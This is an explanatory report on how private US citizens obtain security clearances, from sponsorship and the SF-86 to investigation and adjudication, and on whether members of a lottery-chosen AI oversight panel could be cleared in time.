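# Security clearances for ordinary citizens, and whether an AI oversight panel could be cleared in time

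## What a security clearance is and who can be given one

A security clearance is a decision by the United States government that it can trust a person with classified information, which an official has formally marked as harmful to national security if it were disclosed. Most holders are soldiers, civil servants or employees of defense companies. People who have never worked for the government can get one too, but only when an agency, or a company doing classified work for an agency, has a reason to show them classified information.

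Presidents have written far more of the classification rules than Congress has. Lauren Harper wrote in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026) that executive orders govern classification almost exclusively, with nuclear weapons information as the main exception. A president can therefore change most of the system by signing a new order.

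### Levels of classification

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three levels of classification. An official marks information Confidential if a leak could damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The official must be able to describe the damage, and must choose the lower level when there is significant doubt about which applies. Officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produces it or has others produce it, and only if it concerns certain subjects, such as military plans, intelligence sources, and scientific or technological matters related to national security.

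Some material requires further approval beyond a clearance. A person with a Top Secret clearance cannot read sensitive compartmented information (SCI), a category of intelligence material, until the government separately approves their access. Special access programs similarly restrict access to particular secrets that face an exceptional threat, and the 2009 order limits them to a reasonably small number of people.

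A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, protects nuclear weapons information under the name Restricted Data. The Department of Energy grants two clearances for it, Q and the lower L. The department decides who is eligible under its own procedures, which appear in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

### Eligibility, access and need to know

A security clearance is officially called eligibility, a finding that the government can trust a person with classified information up to a given level. Access is permission to see particular material. *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026), a guide that RAND researchers developed for the US government, warns applicants that eligibility alone does not guarantee access.

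Under the 2009 order, a person needs three things before opening a classified file: eligibility, a signed secrecy agreement, and a need to know. A person has a need to know when someone who already lawfully holds the information judges that the person requires it for a government task. Holders must check requests and challenge any that look unfounded.

An inspector at the Information Security Oversight Office may hold a Top Secret clearance and still have no right to see a file. The office, part of the National Archives, supervises the whole classification system and can inspect agencies on site and demand reports from them. But Executive Order 13526 allows an agency head to limit the office's access to a special access program to its director and one other employee, or, for the most sensitive programs, to the director alone.

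So clearing the members of an oversight body does not determine what they will see. Under the 1995 order that governs clearances, an applicant whom the government finds ineligible can ask for written reasons and a review, but an agency's finding that someone does not need access is final.

### The legal basis

In 1994 Congress required the President to establish procedures for access to classified information that would bind every department and agency, a requirement codified in the U.S. Code (2014). President Bill Clinton issued that order, *Executive Order 12968* (1995), the following year to meet the requirement. Later presidents have amended it but not replaced it.

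The order defines "employee" broadly enough to include people outside the government's own staff. The term covers experts and consultants to an agency, contractors, subcontractors, licensees, grantees, and any other category of person who acts for or on behalf of an agency, as the head of that agency determines.

The *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), better known as SEAD 4, set a single standard for all clearance decisions and apply it to every "covered individual". The Director of National Intelligence issued them as Security Executive Agent, the role in which the Director oversees clearance policy. Covered individuals "are not limited to government employees". They also include contractors, subcontractors, licensees, certificate holders, grantees, experts and consultants. People who work for Congress or the courts and need a clearance from the executive branch are covered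 too, but members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and federal judges appointed by the President are not, and they go through no vetting. Walsh and colleagues confirm that SEAD 4 was still the standard in mid-2026.

Meeting the definition does not entitle anyone to a clearance. Under Executive Order 12968, no title, rank, position or affiliation makes a person eligible. Officials must find that access is "clearly consistent" with national security and must resolve any doubt against the applicant. They decide using thirteen guidelines, which cover matters such as debt, drug use and foreign ties. A citizen chosen by lottery for a government panel would have to meet the same standard as a new hire at a defense company.

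### Why nobody can apply alone

The government clears people for jobs and has no procedure for certifying citizens as generally trustworthy. Executive Order 12968 requires each agency to keep the number of eligible people to the minimum its work needs, and limits requests for eligibility to cases of "demonstrated, foreseeable need". Every applicant therefore needs a sponsor, an agency or cleared company that requests the vetting and can say what the person needs to see.

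The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which does most federal background investigations, says in its *FAQs* for the security officers of private companies that individuals cannot apply for a clearance on their own, and that the employer decides which positions require one and at what level. People who already hold clearances cannot nominate anyone else, according to DCSA's *FAQs* on adjudication. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, said on its *e-QIP* page that applicants can log in to e-QIP, an online system for the vetting questionnaire, only after an official at the sponsoring agency has invited them.

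Volunteers from the general public therefore could not get themselves cleared before entering a lottery for seats on the panel. At least a first round of the draw would have to come before the vetting.

### Routes open to a private citizen

Suppose Congress created a standing body to oversee AI development and filled its seats by lottery. The panelists would have no government career behind them, and most would not have an employer that does classified work. Private citizens can currently get a clearance in four ways, some of which would suit panelists much better than others.

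The most common route is a job with a cleared contractor. Under the industrial security rules in the eCFR, neither a contractor nor its employees may see classified information until the government has found the company eligible. The company then puts forward employees whose tasks require access, and the government decides whether to clear them. DCSA also accepts prospective employees if the company has committed in writing to hire them, they have accepted in writing, and the job will begin within 30 days of the grant of eligibility. A panelist could use this route only if a cleared organization, such as a research institute under contract to run the panel, employed them. That would make members of a public oversight body employees of a government contractor, and AI developers may be government contractors too.

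An agency can also take on a private citizen directly, as a consultant or as a special government employee, the official term for someone who performs temporary or occasional duties for the government. Executive Order 12968 covers experts and consultants by name, and special government employees as people whom an agency employs. A panelist could keep an ordinary job and serve part-time under this arrangement. But a lottery chooses people without regard to their expertise, which is normally why agencies choose consultants.

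Serving on an AI oversight panel would most closely resemble serving on a federal commission or advisory committee, and private citizens on past commissions have received clearances for that work. Neither the 1995 order nor SEAD 4 mentions commissioners specifically, but their general wording covers them as people who act on behalf of an agency or perform work for the executive branch. SEAD 4 would still cover the panel if Congress placed it in the legislative branch, because the definition includes people who work for that branch and whom the executive branch vets.

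The last route is a program for outsiders whose work bears on national infrastructure. *Executive Order 13549*, issued by President Obama in 2010, provides for sharing classified information with state, local and tribal officials and with the private sector. A sponsoring agency decides who is eligible, normally for access no higher than Secret. For Top Secret or SCI, it must find a demonstrated need in the individual case. The private-sector part is for people involved in protecting critical infrastructure, which includes banks and power plants, according to the eCFR. It also covers others who the Secretary of Homeland Security decides need a clearance, and a sympathetic Secretary might interpret that to include panelists. But a standing body should not have to depend on one official's interpretation, and the usual limit of Secret could keep panelists from seeing the material that mattered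 most.

The same order makes an exception for state governors, who may receive classified information after signing a secrecy agreement, with no background investigation, unless the official granting the clearance knows of disqualifying conduct. Presidents can evidently waive the investigation for a whole class of people. But governors have won an election and faced years of public scrutiny, so it would be much harder to justify the same exception for people chosen at random.

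Appointing panelists to a commission as special government employees therefore looks like the best basis for clearing them. A statute could use the existing legal definitions, which are broad enough, but it would need to settle what the orders leave to agencies' discretion. Most importantly, it would need to name a sponsor and require it to submit every panelist for vetting. Without that requirement, an agency that disliked the panel could stall it by doing nothing. The statute would also have to describe the panel's work as a government function that requires classified information, and specify the level, to establish the need for access from the first day.

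Some of the people drawn would fail vetting or drop out, so the panel would need cleared substitutes ready. But an agency that vetted two hundred people to fill twenty seats might well breach the ban on requesting clearances beyond actual requirements, unless Congress declared the reserves part of the requirement. Limited terms are easier to arrange, because Executive Order 12968 already permits eligibility for a temporary need, after the normal investigation, as long as the agency sets a date or event on which it expires.

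Congress could go further and let the panel sponsor its own members. On a plain reading of the 1995 order, any entity within the executive branch that comes into possession of classified information is an "agency", so a panel with its own head and security staff could qualify. It would still depend on other agencies for the files. They would decide whether the panel's members had a need to know, and some of those agencies would be running or buying the AI systems under review. Unless the statute addressed this, the members could all be cleared and still see very few files. At the least, it would have to name someone outside the agency concerned to decide disputes over access.

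### Citizenship

Only United States citizens can receive a normal clearance. Permanent residents do not qualify, however long they have lived in the country. Executive Order 12968, which states the rule, does not distinguish between citizens by birth and by naturalization, although foreign ties can count against either when their application is judged.

The rule has one narrow exception. An agency with compelling reasons may give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access for a specific program or contract. The person may see only information that the United States would release to their own country, and investigators must be able to examine the previous ten years of their life. In industry this permission is called a Limited Access Authorization, and DCSA describes the circumstances that justify one as rare.

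The exception for non-citizens with scarce skills would hardly ever help a panelist, because a lottery doesn't select people for their skills. A panel that needed clearances would have to draw its members only from citizens, which would leave out millions of other residents whom AI also affects.

### The secrecy agreement

Before seeing anything classified, a newly eligible person signs Standard Form 312, the Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement. The signer promises not to disclose classified information to anyone without authority to receive it. The form is a contract with the United States, and the government can sue a signer who breaks it. Executive Order 13526 also requires training, at about the same time, in how to protect the material and in the criminal, civil and administrative penalties for failing to do so.

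Access ends when the need for it ends, but the promise of secrecy binds the signer for life unless the government gives a written release. A panelist who served for one year could not describe a classified finding to a journalist ten years later, even if somebody else had leaked it, because under the 2009 order a leak does not by itself declassify anything. Some secrecy agreements also require signers to submit their writing for government review before publication, which would be a heavy restriction on panelists whose task might include reporting to the public.

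Executive Order 12968 also requires people who want access to consent in writing to let investigators obtain their bank records, credit reports and commercial records of foreign travel. The consent lasts until three years after access ends. Investigators may use it only on certain grounds, such as credible signs that the person is passing secrets to a foreign power, has fallen deeply into debt or has become rich without explanation. While serving, the person must also report violations of the security rules and any contact with people who seek unauthorized access.

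The law thus allows an agency to clear someone picked by lottery for an AI oversight panel, provided that the person is a citizen and the panel has a sponsor. It is much less certain that enough people in a random group of adults, with ordinary debts, habits and relatives abroad, would pass the vetting, or that they would pass soon enough to oversee a technology that changes from month to month.

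## The SF-86 questionnaire and the background investigation

Once an agency has agreed to sponsor someone, vetting begins with the SF-86. The current version is OPM's *Questionnaire for National Security Positions* (2016), and applicants for every level of clearance complete the same form, usually online. OPM estimates that this takes 150 minutes, which seems low for anyone who has not kept a list of old addresses and supervisors. Investigators then check the answers and look for anything the applicant left out.

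Suppose the lottery for an AI oversight panel selects a 38-year-old nurse. In the past ten years she has worked at two hospitals and rented two apartments, moving into the second two years ago. Her husband grew up in Colombia and is now a US citizen, and they have visited his mother in Bogotá three times since 2020. Six years ago a bank sent $2,300 of her credit card debt to a collection agency. She paid it off eight months later and has hardly thought about it since.

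### Refusing to answer, and lying

Answering the SF-86 is voluntary, but OPM warns that investigators cannot complete an investigation if the applicant withholds any item, so refusing ends the process in practice. A court can order people to appear for jury duty, but nobody can currently be made to go through clearance vetting, so some people drawn for a panel would probably decline the seat after reading the form.

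Lying on the form is much riskier than refusing to answer. An applicant who knowingly falsifies or conceals an important fact commits a felony under section 1001 of the federal criminal code, punishable by a fine, up to five years in prison, or both. Dishonesty is also a ground for denying a clearance, even if the truth would not have hurt the applicant's chances.

In return, OPM assures applicants that the government will not use their truthful answers about drugs or the misuse of computer systems, or anything it learns from those answers, as evidence against them in a later criminal case. This protection applies to private citizens as well as federal employees. Officials can still weigh the same answers when they decide on the clearance.

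### What applicants have to report

Each subject on the SF-86 has its own look-back period. Most run for seven or ten years, but some questions cover the applicant's whole life.

| Subject | How far back |
|---|---|
| Homes | 10 years, without gaps |
| Jobs, self-employment and unemployment | 10 years, without gaps; 7 years for firings and discipline |
| Schools | 10 years, plus any earlier degree or diploma |
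| Close relatives | No limit, living or dead |
| Foreign contacts | 7 years |
| Foreign travel | 7 years |
| Foreign citizenship, passports, real estate and voting | Ever |
| Arrests, charges and convictions | 7 years; ever for the most serious, and for any charge involving guns, alcohol or drugs |
| Illegal drugs | 7 years; ever for use while cleared or in certain public safety jobs |
| Harm from drinking | 7 years; ever for treatment |
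| Bankruptcy, unpaid taxes and bad debts | 7 years; ever for gambling problems |
| Mental health | Ever for hospitalization, certain court orders and certain diagnoses |
| Misuse of computer systems | 7 years |
| Civil court cases | 10 years |
| Terrorism and violent overthrow of the government | Ever |

#### Homes, jobs and references

The nurse has to list both apartments and both hospitals, with no month missing. If she had spent a summer out of work, she would need to name somebody who could confirm it and explain how she supported herself.

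For every address in the last three years, she must also name someone who knew her there, other than her husband or another relative. Because she moved two years ago, she needs someone from the old building as well as the new one, and she may no longer have a phone number for anyone at the old one. She must also list three people who know her well and who between them have known her for at least the last seven years. None of them may be a relative or appear elsewhere on the form. So she needs at least five people outside her family, not counting her supervisors, before she reaches any question about her conduct. This could be harder for people who have moved often or who live quiet lives, and a lottery will select many people in both groups.

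#### Family and foreign ties

The family section covers parents, stepparents, siblings, children and parents-in-law. For her husband, the nurse gives his date and place of birth, any other names he has used, and the number of a document that proves his citizenship. Her mother-in-law is a foreign citizen living abroad, so the nurse must also report how and how often they keep in touch, who employs her mother-in-law, and any connection her mother-in-law has to a foreign government, military or intelligence service.

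The family section does not cover brothers-in-law, but the nurse may still have to list her husband's brother in Medellín as a foreign contact. Applicants must list foreign citizens with whom they or their spouses have had close or continuing contact in the last seven years and share a bond of affection, influence, common interests or obligation. The nurse must also report the total of any financial support she has ever given her mother-in-law, but many immigrant families send money home every month without keeping a tally.

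She must also list each of the three trips to Bogotá separately, with its dates, length and purpose. She answers questions about each one, such as whether police or customs officers detained her or whether anybody showed undue interest in her job.

#### Police record, drugs and money

Applicants must report arrests and charges even if a court dismissed the case or sealed the record, with a narrow exception for certain federal drug convictions that a court has expunged. People who believe expungement legally erases an offense could easily get this question wrong. Applicants can leave out traffic fines under $300 if alcohol and drugs were not involved.

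Many people could also answer the drug questions incorrectly. Federal law determines what counts as illegal use, so someone who bought cannabis from a licensed shop in Colorado four years ago has to report it. The questions normally cover the past seven years, but that limit doesn't apply if the person used drugs while holding a clearance, while working in law enforcement, or while in a job "directly and immediately affecting the public safety". A nurse who has used drugs illegally might reasonably wonder whether that last phrase includes her, and should ask her sponsor's security office.

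The questions about money cover, among other things, bankruptcy, unpaid taxes, evictions for unpaid rent, repossessions, loan defaults, court judgments and any debt more than 120 days overdue. A separate question covers accounts that went to a collection agency in the last seven years. The nurse's credit card debt is six years old, so she has to report it even though she has paid it in full.

#### Mental health and associations

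OPM assures applicants that treatment alone is not a reason to refuse a clearance, and that seeking care may count in their favor. The questions cover court orders, hospitalization for a mental health condition, and seven diagnoses, including schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and borderline personality disorder. People who answer no to all of these must say whether they have any condition that substantially affects their judgment or reliability. Someone with sound judgment who saw a counselor after a divorce can truthfully answer no to every question.

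The section on associations covers membership in terrorist groups and in organizations that use violence to overthrow the government or to stop others from exercising their constitutional rights. Nearly everyone can answer no in a minute or two. The section does not cover ordinary political activity, which matters because the panel ought to include people with strong opinions about the government and AI companies.

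#### Permission to check

At the end of the form, applicants sign releases that let investigators collect information from schools, employers, landlords, credit bureaus, shops and the police. The general release covers public social media posts, but applicants do not have to hand over passwords or log in to private accounts. Applicants who answered yes to a mental health question sign a further release, valid for at most a year, that lets their doctor or therapist tell the investigator whether the applicant has a condition that could impair their judgment.

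### Rejected forms

The investigating agency can send an application back before it starts work. The Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that runs vetting reform, reported a rejection rate of 2.9% for the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June) in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). That was down from 3.9% two quarters earlier but still above the 1% target. Typical reasons are incomplete paperwork, missing fingerprints and a request for the wrong level of investigation. Each rejected case takes an average of 12.5 days to correct.

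At that rate, a panel of a hundred people would have about three applications returned. The real number could be higher, because the 2.9% rate covers many applicants who have filled in the form before and whose employers have security offices that check it for them. A new panel would have neither advantage. But the problem is easy to prevent. The blank SF-86 is public, so the organizers could send it to everyone on the shortlist and have experienced staff check each completed form before it is submitted.

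### The Personnel Vetting Questionnaire

In November 2023 the White House budget office approved the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire (PVQ), which will replace both the SF-86 and the shorter forms for less sensitive federal jobs. According to OPM's notice in the Federal Register (2022), everyone completes Part A, people in positions of public trust add Part B, and applicants for a clearance complete A, B and C. Someone who later moves to a more sensitive job fills in only the missing parts. OPM also simplified the wording and shortened many of the look-back periods, though it lengthened a few in Part A.

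#### Marijuana

The PVQ separates marijuana from other drugs, which OPM described as a response to "changing societal norms". Federal News Network's *Goodbye SF-86?* reports that applicants first answer whether they have used marijuana in the last 90 days, and that more detailed questions about their history follow. The SF-86 covers marijuana and heroin in the same seven-year question.

The new section is stricter in places. ClearanceJobs' *Marijuana Use and Involvement in the New Security Clearance Questionnaire* (2024) notes that the 90-day question includes legal use, such as smoking in Canada or Thailand, while the SF-86 covers only illegal use. Applicants must also disclose any use while in a position of trust, however long ago it was. But involvement other than use has a five-year limit, so a police officer who sold marijuana six years ago would not have to mention it. ClearanceJobs'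 *Drug Use and Involvement Excluding Marijuana in the New Security Clearance Application* (2024) found the same anomaly in the questions on other drugs.

The 90-day question will help applicants more at some agencies than at others. John Berry, a lawyer who has handled clearance cases since 1999, told Federal News Network that the Defense Department would probably allow applicants somewhat more leeway. He expected intelligence agencies to be less relaxed, since they can ask about earlier use during a polygraph. Marijuana also remains illegal under federal law.

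#### Mental health, money and foreign contacts

The PVQ limits many of its mental health questions to hospitalization and treatment in the past five years, while the SF-86 has no time limit. Berry called this change helpful and recalled that depression and anxiety alone could once trigger a closer review.

The financial questions go back five years instead of seven. The PVQ also drops the separate questions about gambling, defaulted loans and accounts in collection. William Henderson, a retired federal investigator who writes for ClearanceJobs, argues that little is lost, because applicants must still disclose any debt that was more than 120 days overdue in those five years. But the nurse cleared her debt more than five years ago, so she would report it on the SF-86 and could leave it off the PVQ.

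She might also have fewer foreign contacts to list. The PVQ question covers people the applicant feels affection for, people the applicant has obligations to, and people who know something that could be used to pressure the applicant. If she has met her husband's brother twice and has no particular tie to him, she may no longer need to list him, but she would still need to list her mother-in-law.

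#### When the new form will arrive

Very few people have used the PVQ so far. The Performance Accountability Council reported that the government collected just over 300 PVQs in the third quarter of fiscal 2026. DCSA had begun using the form in April for the updates that people with clearances submit every five years, so most of these users had probably been through vetting before. There is little evidence yet of how well first-time applicants cope with it.

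The council's target for using the PVQ in all types of vetting is September 2027. Henderson's article had given spring 2026 as the projected date, so another delay would not be surprising. A panel that starts work before late 2027 should plan on the SF-86 and its longer look-back periods.

### The investigation, step by step

*Overbaugh Written Statement* (2026), DCSA's testimony to a House committee, lists 426,400 investigations at the Secret level and 142,800 at Top Secret in the agency's recent workload. The agency also ran about 1.6 million quick checks of criminal history. Two hundred panelists would add very little to this workload, so the panel's size is unlikely to be an obstacle. The level of clearance matters more because investigators do far more work in person for Top Secret than for Secret.

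The government has traditionally sorted investigations into five tiers, with Secret cases in Tier 3 and Top Secret cases in Tier 5. It is now moving to three tiers for low, moderate and high risk, with Secret cases in the moderate tier and Top Secret cases in the high tier. In April 2026 the FBI became the first agency approved to investigate under the new standards, according to the Performance Accountability Council, and all the others are due to follow by the end of September 2027. The basic steps are similar under both systems.

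#### Fingerprints and records

The nurse's sponsor submits her form and fingerprints, and the FBI checks the fingerprints against its criminal records. Investigators search the files of other federal agencies and ask local police and courts about her. They may also run federal record checks on her husband and close relatives, even though only she has applied for a clearance.

They also obtain her credit report. If she has frozen her credit file, as many people do to guard against identity theft, she must lift the freeze or the investigation may stall. The report may still show the old credit card debt, which she paid off years ago. If she has forgotten to list it, an investigator will want to know whether she left it out on purpose, which is more awkward to discuss than the debt itself.

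The next step is to confirm where she has lived, worked and studied. Much of this happens by letter, database or phone.

For a Secret clearance, the investigation may end there if nothing needs explaining. Not every Secret case includes an interview, but an investigator can arrange one to settle a particular question. The nurse might well get a call about her relative abroad and her past debt, even though neither is unusual. A colleague with no debts or family overseas might never speak to an investigator.

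#### Interviews

A Top Secret investigation routinely includes an interview with the applicant. The investigator goes through the form and asks the nurse to explain or correct her answers. She must bring photo identification, and the investigator may ask for other papers, such as proof of payment to the collection agency. OPM advises applicants to accept the first available date, because postponing delays the case and refusing the interview can end it.

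Investigators then talk to people who know her, usually starting with the references, neighbors, supervisors and colleagues she has named. They also look for people she didn't name, who may be less inclined to flatter her. They may contact her current employer even if she has asked them not to, so a panelist can't count on keeping the application secret at work.

Investigators can go back further than the form's look-back periods when they need to resolve a problem. An old debt that the nurse could leave off the PVQ might still come up if her credit report suggested a longer pattern.

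#### The polygraph and other extra steps

Some agencies require additional checks for people who will see the agency's most sensitive material. *Security Clearance Process*, the U.S. Intelligence Community's guide for job applicants, says that some of the community's agencies require a polygraph. The examiner may ask about crime, illegal drugs, false answers on security forms, espionage, sabotage, terrorism and the compromise of classified information. Some agencies also require a psychological or medical evaluation.

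An ordinary Secret or Top Secret clearance does not require a polygraph, but panelists might face one depending on whose files they needed to read. If they needed intelligence reports on foreign AI programs, the agency that owned the reports might insist on its own polygraph, and some volunteers would presumably drop out. Congress could settle in advance which checks a panelist must pass. Otherwise, each agency could add its own requirements when the panel asked for its files.

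#### Why first-time applicants take more work

An agency may be able to reuse an earlier investigation of an applicant. The U.S. Intelligence Community may rely on another agency's investigation if it is less than seven years old, or ask only for an update. The reforms also include shortcuts for people who change jobs within the system or return after a break.

None of this helps the nurse, because investigators have to confirm every address and job from scratch and have no earlier form to compare her answers with. The government plans to fill in parts of the PVQ automatically from past records, but it has few records on someone who has never worked for it. She is also new to the process and may not realize that a three-month gap between jobs matters, or that her credit freeze could delay the case.

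She can at least follow her application's progress online, through a platform the government launched in early 2026. Applicants and agencies had regularly complained that they could not find out what was happening. A panel would benefit more from a staff member whose job was to chase missing documents and unreturned calls, as security officers at large defense companies do.

### AI in background checks

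DCSA has started using AI to speed up parts of this work. In June, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quoted an agency official who described using AI for "little tiny decisions" that then go up to a human. The time savings in the headline are for particular tasks, and complete investigations still took weeks or months in the same quarter. Better software may not speed up some of the slowest steps, such as finding the nurse's former neighbor and persuading them to talk.

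In its 2026 plan, DCSA promises that "people will own every trust decision", with technology speeding up their work. But the Performance Accountability Council describes a service called eVetting that automates the decision in less complex cases and saves agencies a manual review. By mid-2026, 39 agencies used it, out of a target of 68. DCSA's promise is hard to reconcile with eVetting unless DCSA considers a person to own a decision that software made under rules people wrote. The difference probably matters little to an applicant with a spotless record. A person would be more likely to read the nurse's file because she has family in Colombia.

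Automation could therefore speed up clearance for some panelists much more than for others. Those with simple histories would be cleared early, while people with relatives abroad, patchy employment or past debts would wait for a human reviewer. If the panel filled its seats in the order that clearances arrived, it would be less representative of the public than the lottery was meant to make it. The organizers could avoid this by waiting until a full, balanced group had been cleared, but the panel would then start later.

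### Continuous vetting

Checks continue after the government grants a clearance. The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders every few years. Under continuous vetting, automated systems check criminal, financial and other records for as long as a person is eligible, and send an alert when something new appears, such as an arrest. The Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR* reported that the government had already enrolled its national security workforce in continuous vetting.

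In May 2026 DCSA announced that defense contractor employees would no longer need periodic reinvestigations. Instead they submit an updated questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level. At the end of June the agency ended periodic reinvestigations for nearly everyone else too. Somebody still has to look into the alerts, and the Performance Accountability Council gave this follow-up as one reason DCSA's number of open cases grew in the spring.

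A panelist with a two-year term would probably never reach the five-year update, but would be subject to the automated checks from the start. If the nurse fell behind on a loan halfway through her term, officials might ask her to explain it, and in a serious case they could suspend her access while they investigated. Anyone with a clearance is treated the same way, but the monitoring is more delicate for an oversight panel because the executive branch would be watching the private affairs of people whose job might be to criticize it. A statute could reduce the risk of abuse by requiring the government to give the panel's chair prompt notice and reasons whenever it suspended a member, and by having a cleared substitute fill the seat in the meantime.

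## How adjudicators decide

When the investigators finish, their file goes to an adjudicator, an official trained to decide clearance cases. Under SEAD 4, the adjudicator can grant eligibility only if doing so is "clearly consistent with the interests of the United States", and any doubt counts against the applicant.

In a criminal trial, jurors must presume the defendant innocent and acquit unless the prosecution proves guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. In a contested clearance case, the government needs only "substantial evidence" of a problem. *ISCR Case No. 25-00687* (Harvey, 2026), a ruling by a judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA), defined this as "more than a scintilla but less than a preponderance". The government can therefore establish a damaging fact without showing that it is more likely true than false. The applicant then has to explain the problem or show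 that it no longer matters. The ruling also cited the Supreme Court's 1988 view that clearance decisions should "err, if they must, on the side of denials".

Refusing someone a clearance is not a finding of disloyalty, as Harvey's ruling states explicitly, but a rejected panelist's neighbors might not see the difference. Congress could prevent this embarrassment by keeping the names of people drawn in the lottery private until they were cleared.

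### The thirteen guidelines

Adjudicators judge every case under the same thirteen headings, from A to M.

| Guideline | What can count against an applicant |
|---|---|
| A. Allegiance | Supporting terrorism, spying, sabotage, or the use of force or other illegal means to influence a government |
| B. Foreign influence | Relatives, friends or property abroad that could expose the applicant to pressure |
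| C. Foreign preference | Putting another country's interests before those of the United States |
| D. Sexual behavior | Sexual crimes, compulsive behavior, or conduct that invites blackmail |
| E. Personal conduct | Dishonesty, rule-breaking, or refusing to cooperate with vetting |
| F. Financial considerations | Unpaid debts and taxes, or wealth with no visible source |
| G. Alcohol consumption | Drunk driving, drinking at work, or heavy drinking that impairs judgment |
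| H. Drug involvement | Illegal drug use, or misuse of prescription drugs and other substances |
| I. Psychological conditions | Conditions or behavior that cast doubt on judgment or reliability |
| J. Criminal conduct | Crimes, including some that never led to a charge |
| K. Handling protected information | Leaking or mishandling government secrets or an employer's confidential information |
| L. Outside activities | Work that conflicts with the duty to keep secrets |
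| M. Use of information technology | Hacking, or using computer systems without permission |

Each guideline begins with a security concern, followed by a list of facts that could disqualify an applicant and a list of mitigating conditions, which are facts that could outweigh the concern. Under the alcohol guideline, for instance, the concern is that heavy drinkers may show poor judgment or fail to control their impulses. A drunk-driving incident could disqualify an applicant, while a completed treatment program or many years without another incident could mitigate it. Adjudicators have to decide how much each fact matters, because the lists do not assign scores.

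Some of the wording could affect people who would be useful on an AI oversight panel. Guideline L covers paid or volunteer work for any American or foreign organization that analyzes, discusses or publishes material on defense, intelligence, foreign affairs or protected technology. A retired teacher who writes a newsletter for a group campaigning against autonomous weapons might have to stop writing it, unless a security office found that the work posed no conflict. Under Guideline K, a former employee of an AI company who had passed internal documents to a journalist would have to explain the disclosure.

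Guideline A extends to "association or sympathy" with people who use illegal means to influence federal, state or local government. Read literally, that includes somebody who cheered on an unlawful sit-in at a state capitol. Most adjudicators would probably ignore that, but a hostile one could use the wording against a political activist.

### The whole person

SEAD 4 calls for "an overall common sense judgment" of the applicant's life, favorable facts included, which officials call the whole-person concept. Adjudicators consider nine factors when they assess something an applicant has done:

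- how serious and extensive it was
- the circumstances, including whether the person knew what they were taking part in
- how often and how recently it happened
- the person's age and maturity at the time
- how far they acted voluntarily
- whether they have since changed their behavior
- why they did it
- whether it exposes them to pressure or blackmail
- how likely it is to continue or happen again

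These factors help many ordinary people. Most of them favor someone who stole from a shop at 18 but has stayed out of trouble for the twenty years since. But the whole-person concept also allows several minor problems to persuade an adjudicator that an applicant is unreliable, even if none of them is enough for a refusal under its own guideline.

A serious problem under one guideline can also be enough on its own to deny a clearance, even if it happened long ago and only once. Good conduct elsewhere may not remove the doubt it creates, and the adjudicator has to resolve that doubt against the applicant. The nurse's excellent record at two hospitals would help her little if she had recently committed insurance fraud. An agency that finds reliable and serious adverse information can even stop the investigation before collecting the rest of the evidence.

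### Honesty and cooperation

Guideline E, on personal conduct, deserves the most attention from first-time applicants, because they can fail it during the vetting itself. Under SEAD 4, refusing to give investigators full, frank and truthful answers will normally lead to a denial or end the process. So will failing to cooperate without reasonable cause, for example by skipping the interview, declining to sign the releases, or refusing a medical evaluation or polygraph that the agency is entitled to require.

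The guideline also covers deliberate lies and omissions on the questionnaire, or in statements to an employer, an investigator or a doctor advising on the case. Adjudicators may also consider breaches of client confidentiality, violent or disruptive behavior, serious misuse of an employer's time, and association with criminals. They may consider anything that could damage the applicant's reputation if it came out, since a foreign intelligence service might use it for blackmail. Something the applicant did abroad can count if it is illegal in the United States, even if it was legal in that country.

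An honest mistake is not falsification, so the nurse would not have falsified her form if she forgot that her credit card debt had gone to a collection agency. But adjudicators don't have to take her word for it, and can infer her intention from the circumstances. If she remembered the debt a week after submitting the form, she should report it immediately, because a prompt correction counts in her favor only if she makes it before anyone confronts her.

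Other mitigating conditions include the passage of time, the offense being minor, and counseling that has changed the person's behavior. Applicants also have a defense if they withheld information largely because a lawyer or security official advised them to, provided they cooperated fully once they learned they had to disclose it. This could protect panelists who received bad advice from the panel's staff.

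#### A case about unpaid taxes

The DOHA ruling of May 2026 shows how much honesty can matter. The applicant was a 49-year-old woman who had held a clearance since 2007 and needed a Top Secret clearance for a new job with a contractor. She owed about $40,100 in federal income tax, some of it dating back to 2016. In 2023 she made a profit of about $90,000 on her house, but she spent all of it on things other than her taxes and could not explain to the judge why. She also had four overdue debts to another creditor.

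Harvey nevertheless decided the financial issues in her favor. She had filed her late returns and was by then paying the tax authorities $620 a month under a payment plan. She had also settled two of the four other debts and was working on the rest.

She lost because she answered "No" on her security forms, in December 2022 and again in April 2023, when asked whether she had failed to file or pay taxes in the previous seven years. She told the judge that the first answer might have been a slip or a misreading, and that she gave the second because she had a payment plan.

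Harvey did not believe her. A judge had questioned her about her taxes at a 2018 hearing before granting her a clearance, and she had filled in several security forms over the years. Her installments to the tax authorities were also a reminder that she had not paid on time. Harvey concluded that she had lied deliberately, and that lying twice still cast doubt on her reliability.

She had also answered "No" to the tax question on her 2018 form, but she described her tax problems in the comments, and Harvey commended her for disclosing them. Panelists who are unsure how to answer a question should likewise explain the facts in the comments. If they made a mistake, their excuse would be more believable than hers, since most would never have seen the form before.

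### Alcohol, crime and mental health

Under Guideline G, a single arrest for drunk driving or regular binge drinking that impairs judgment can raise a concern, even if the applicant has no diagnosis of alcohol use disorder. Someone with a more serious history can overcome the concern by acknowledging the problem, following treatment advice, and showing a steady record of drinking less or not at all.

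Criminal conduct matters even without a conviction. Adjudicators may rely on a credible allegation or the applicant's own admission, and a string of minor offenses can count even if none would alone. Being on parole or probation is also a concern. Adjudicators weigh these concerns against the time since the offense, compensation paid to victims, education, steady work and service to the community. So some people with criminal records could be cleared if a lottery selected them.

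Many applicants worry most about mental health. Counseling alone cannot count against them, but SEAD 4 lets adjudicators consider hospitalization, even if voluntary, and failure to follow prescribed treatment. Adjudicators may also consider behavior that suggests an undiagnosed condition, but they should consult a mental health professional acceptable to the government.

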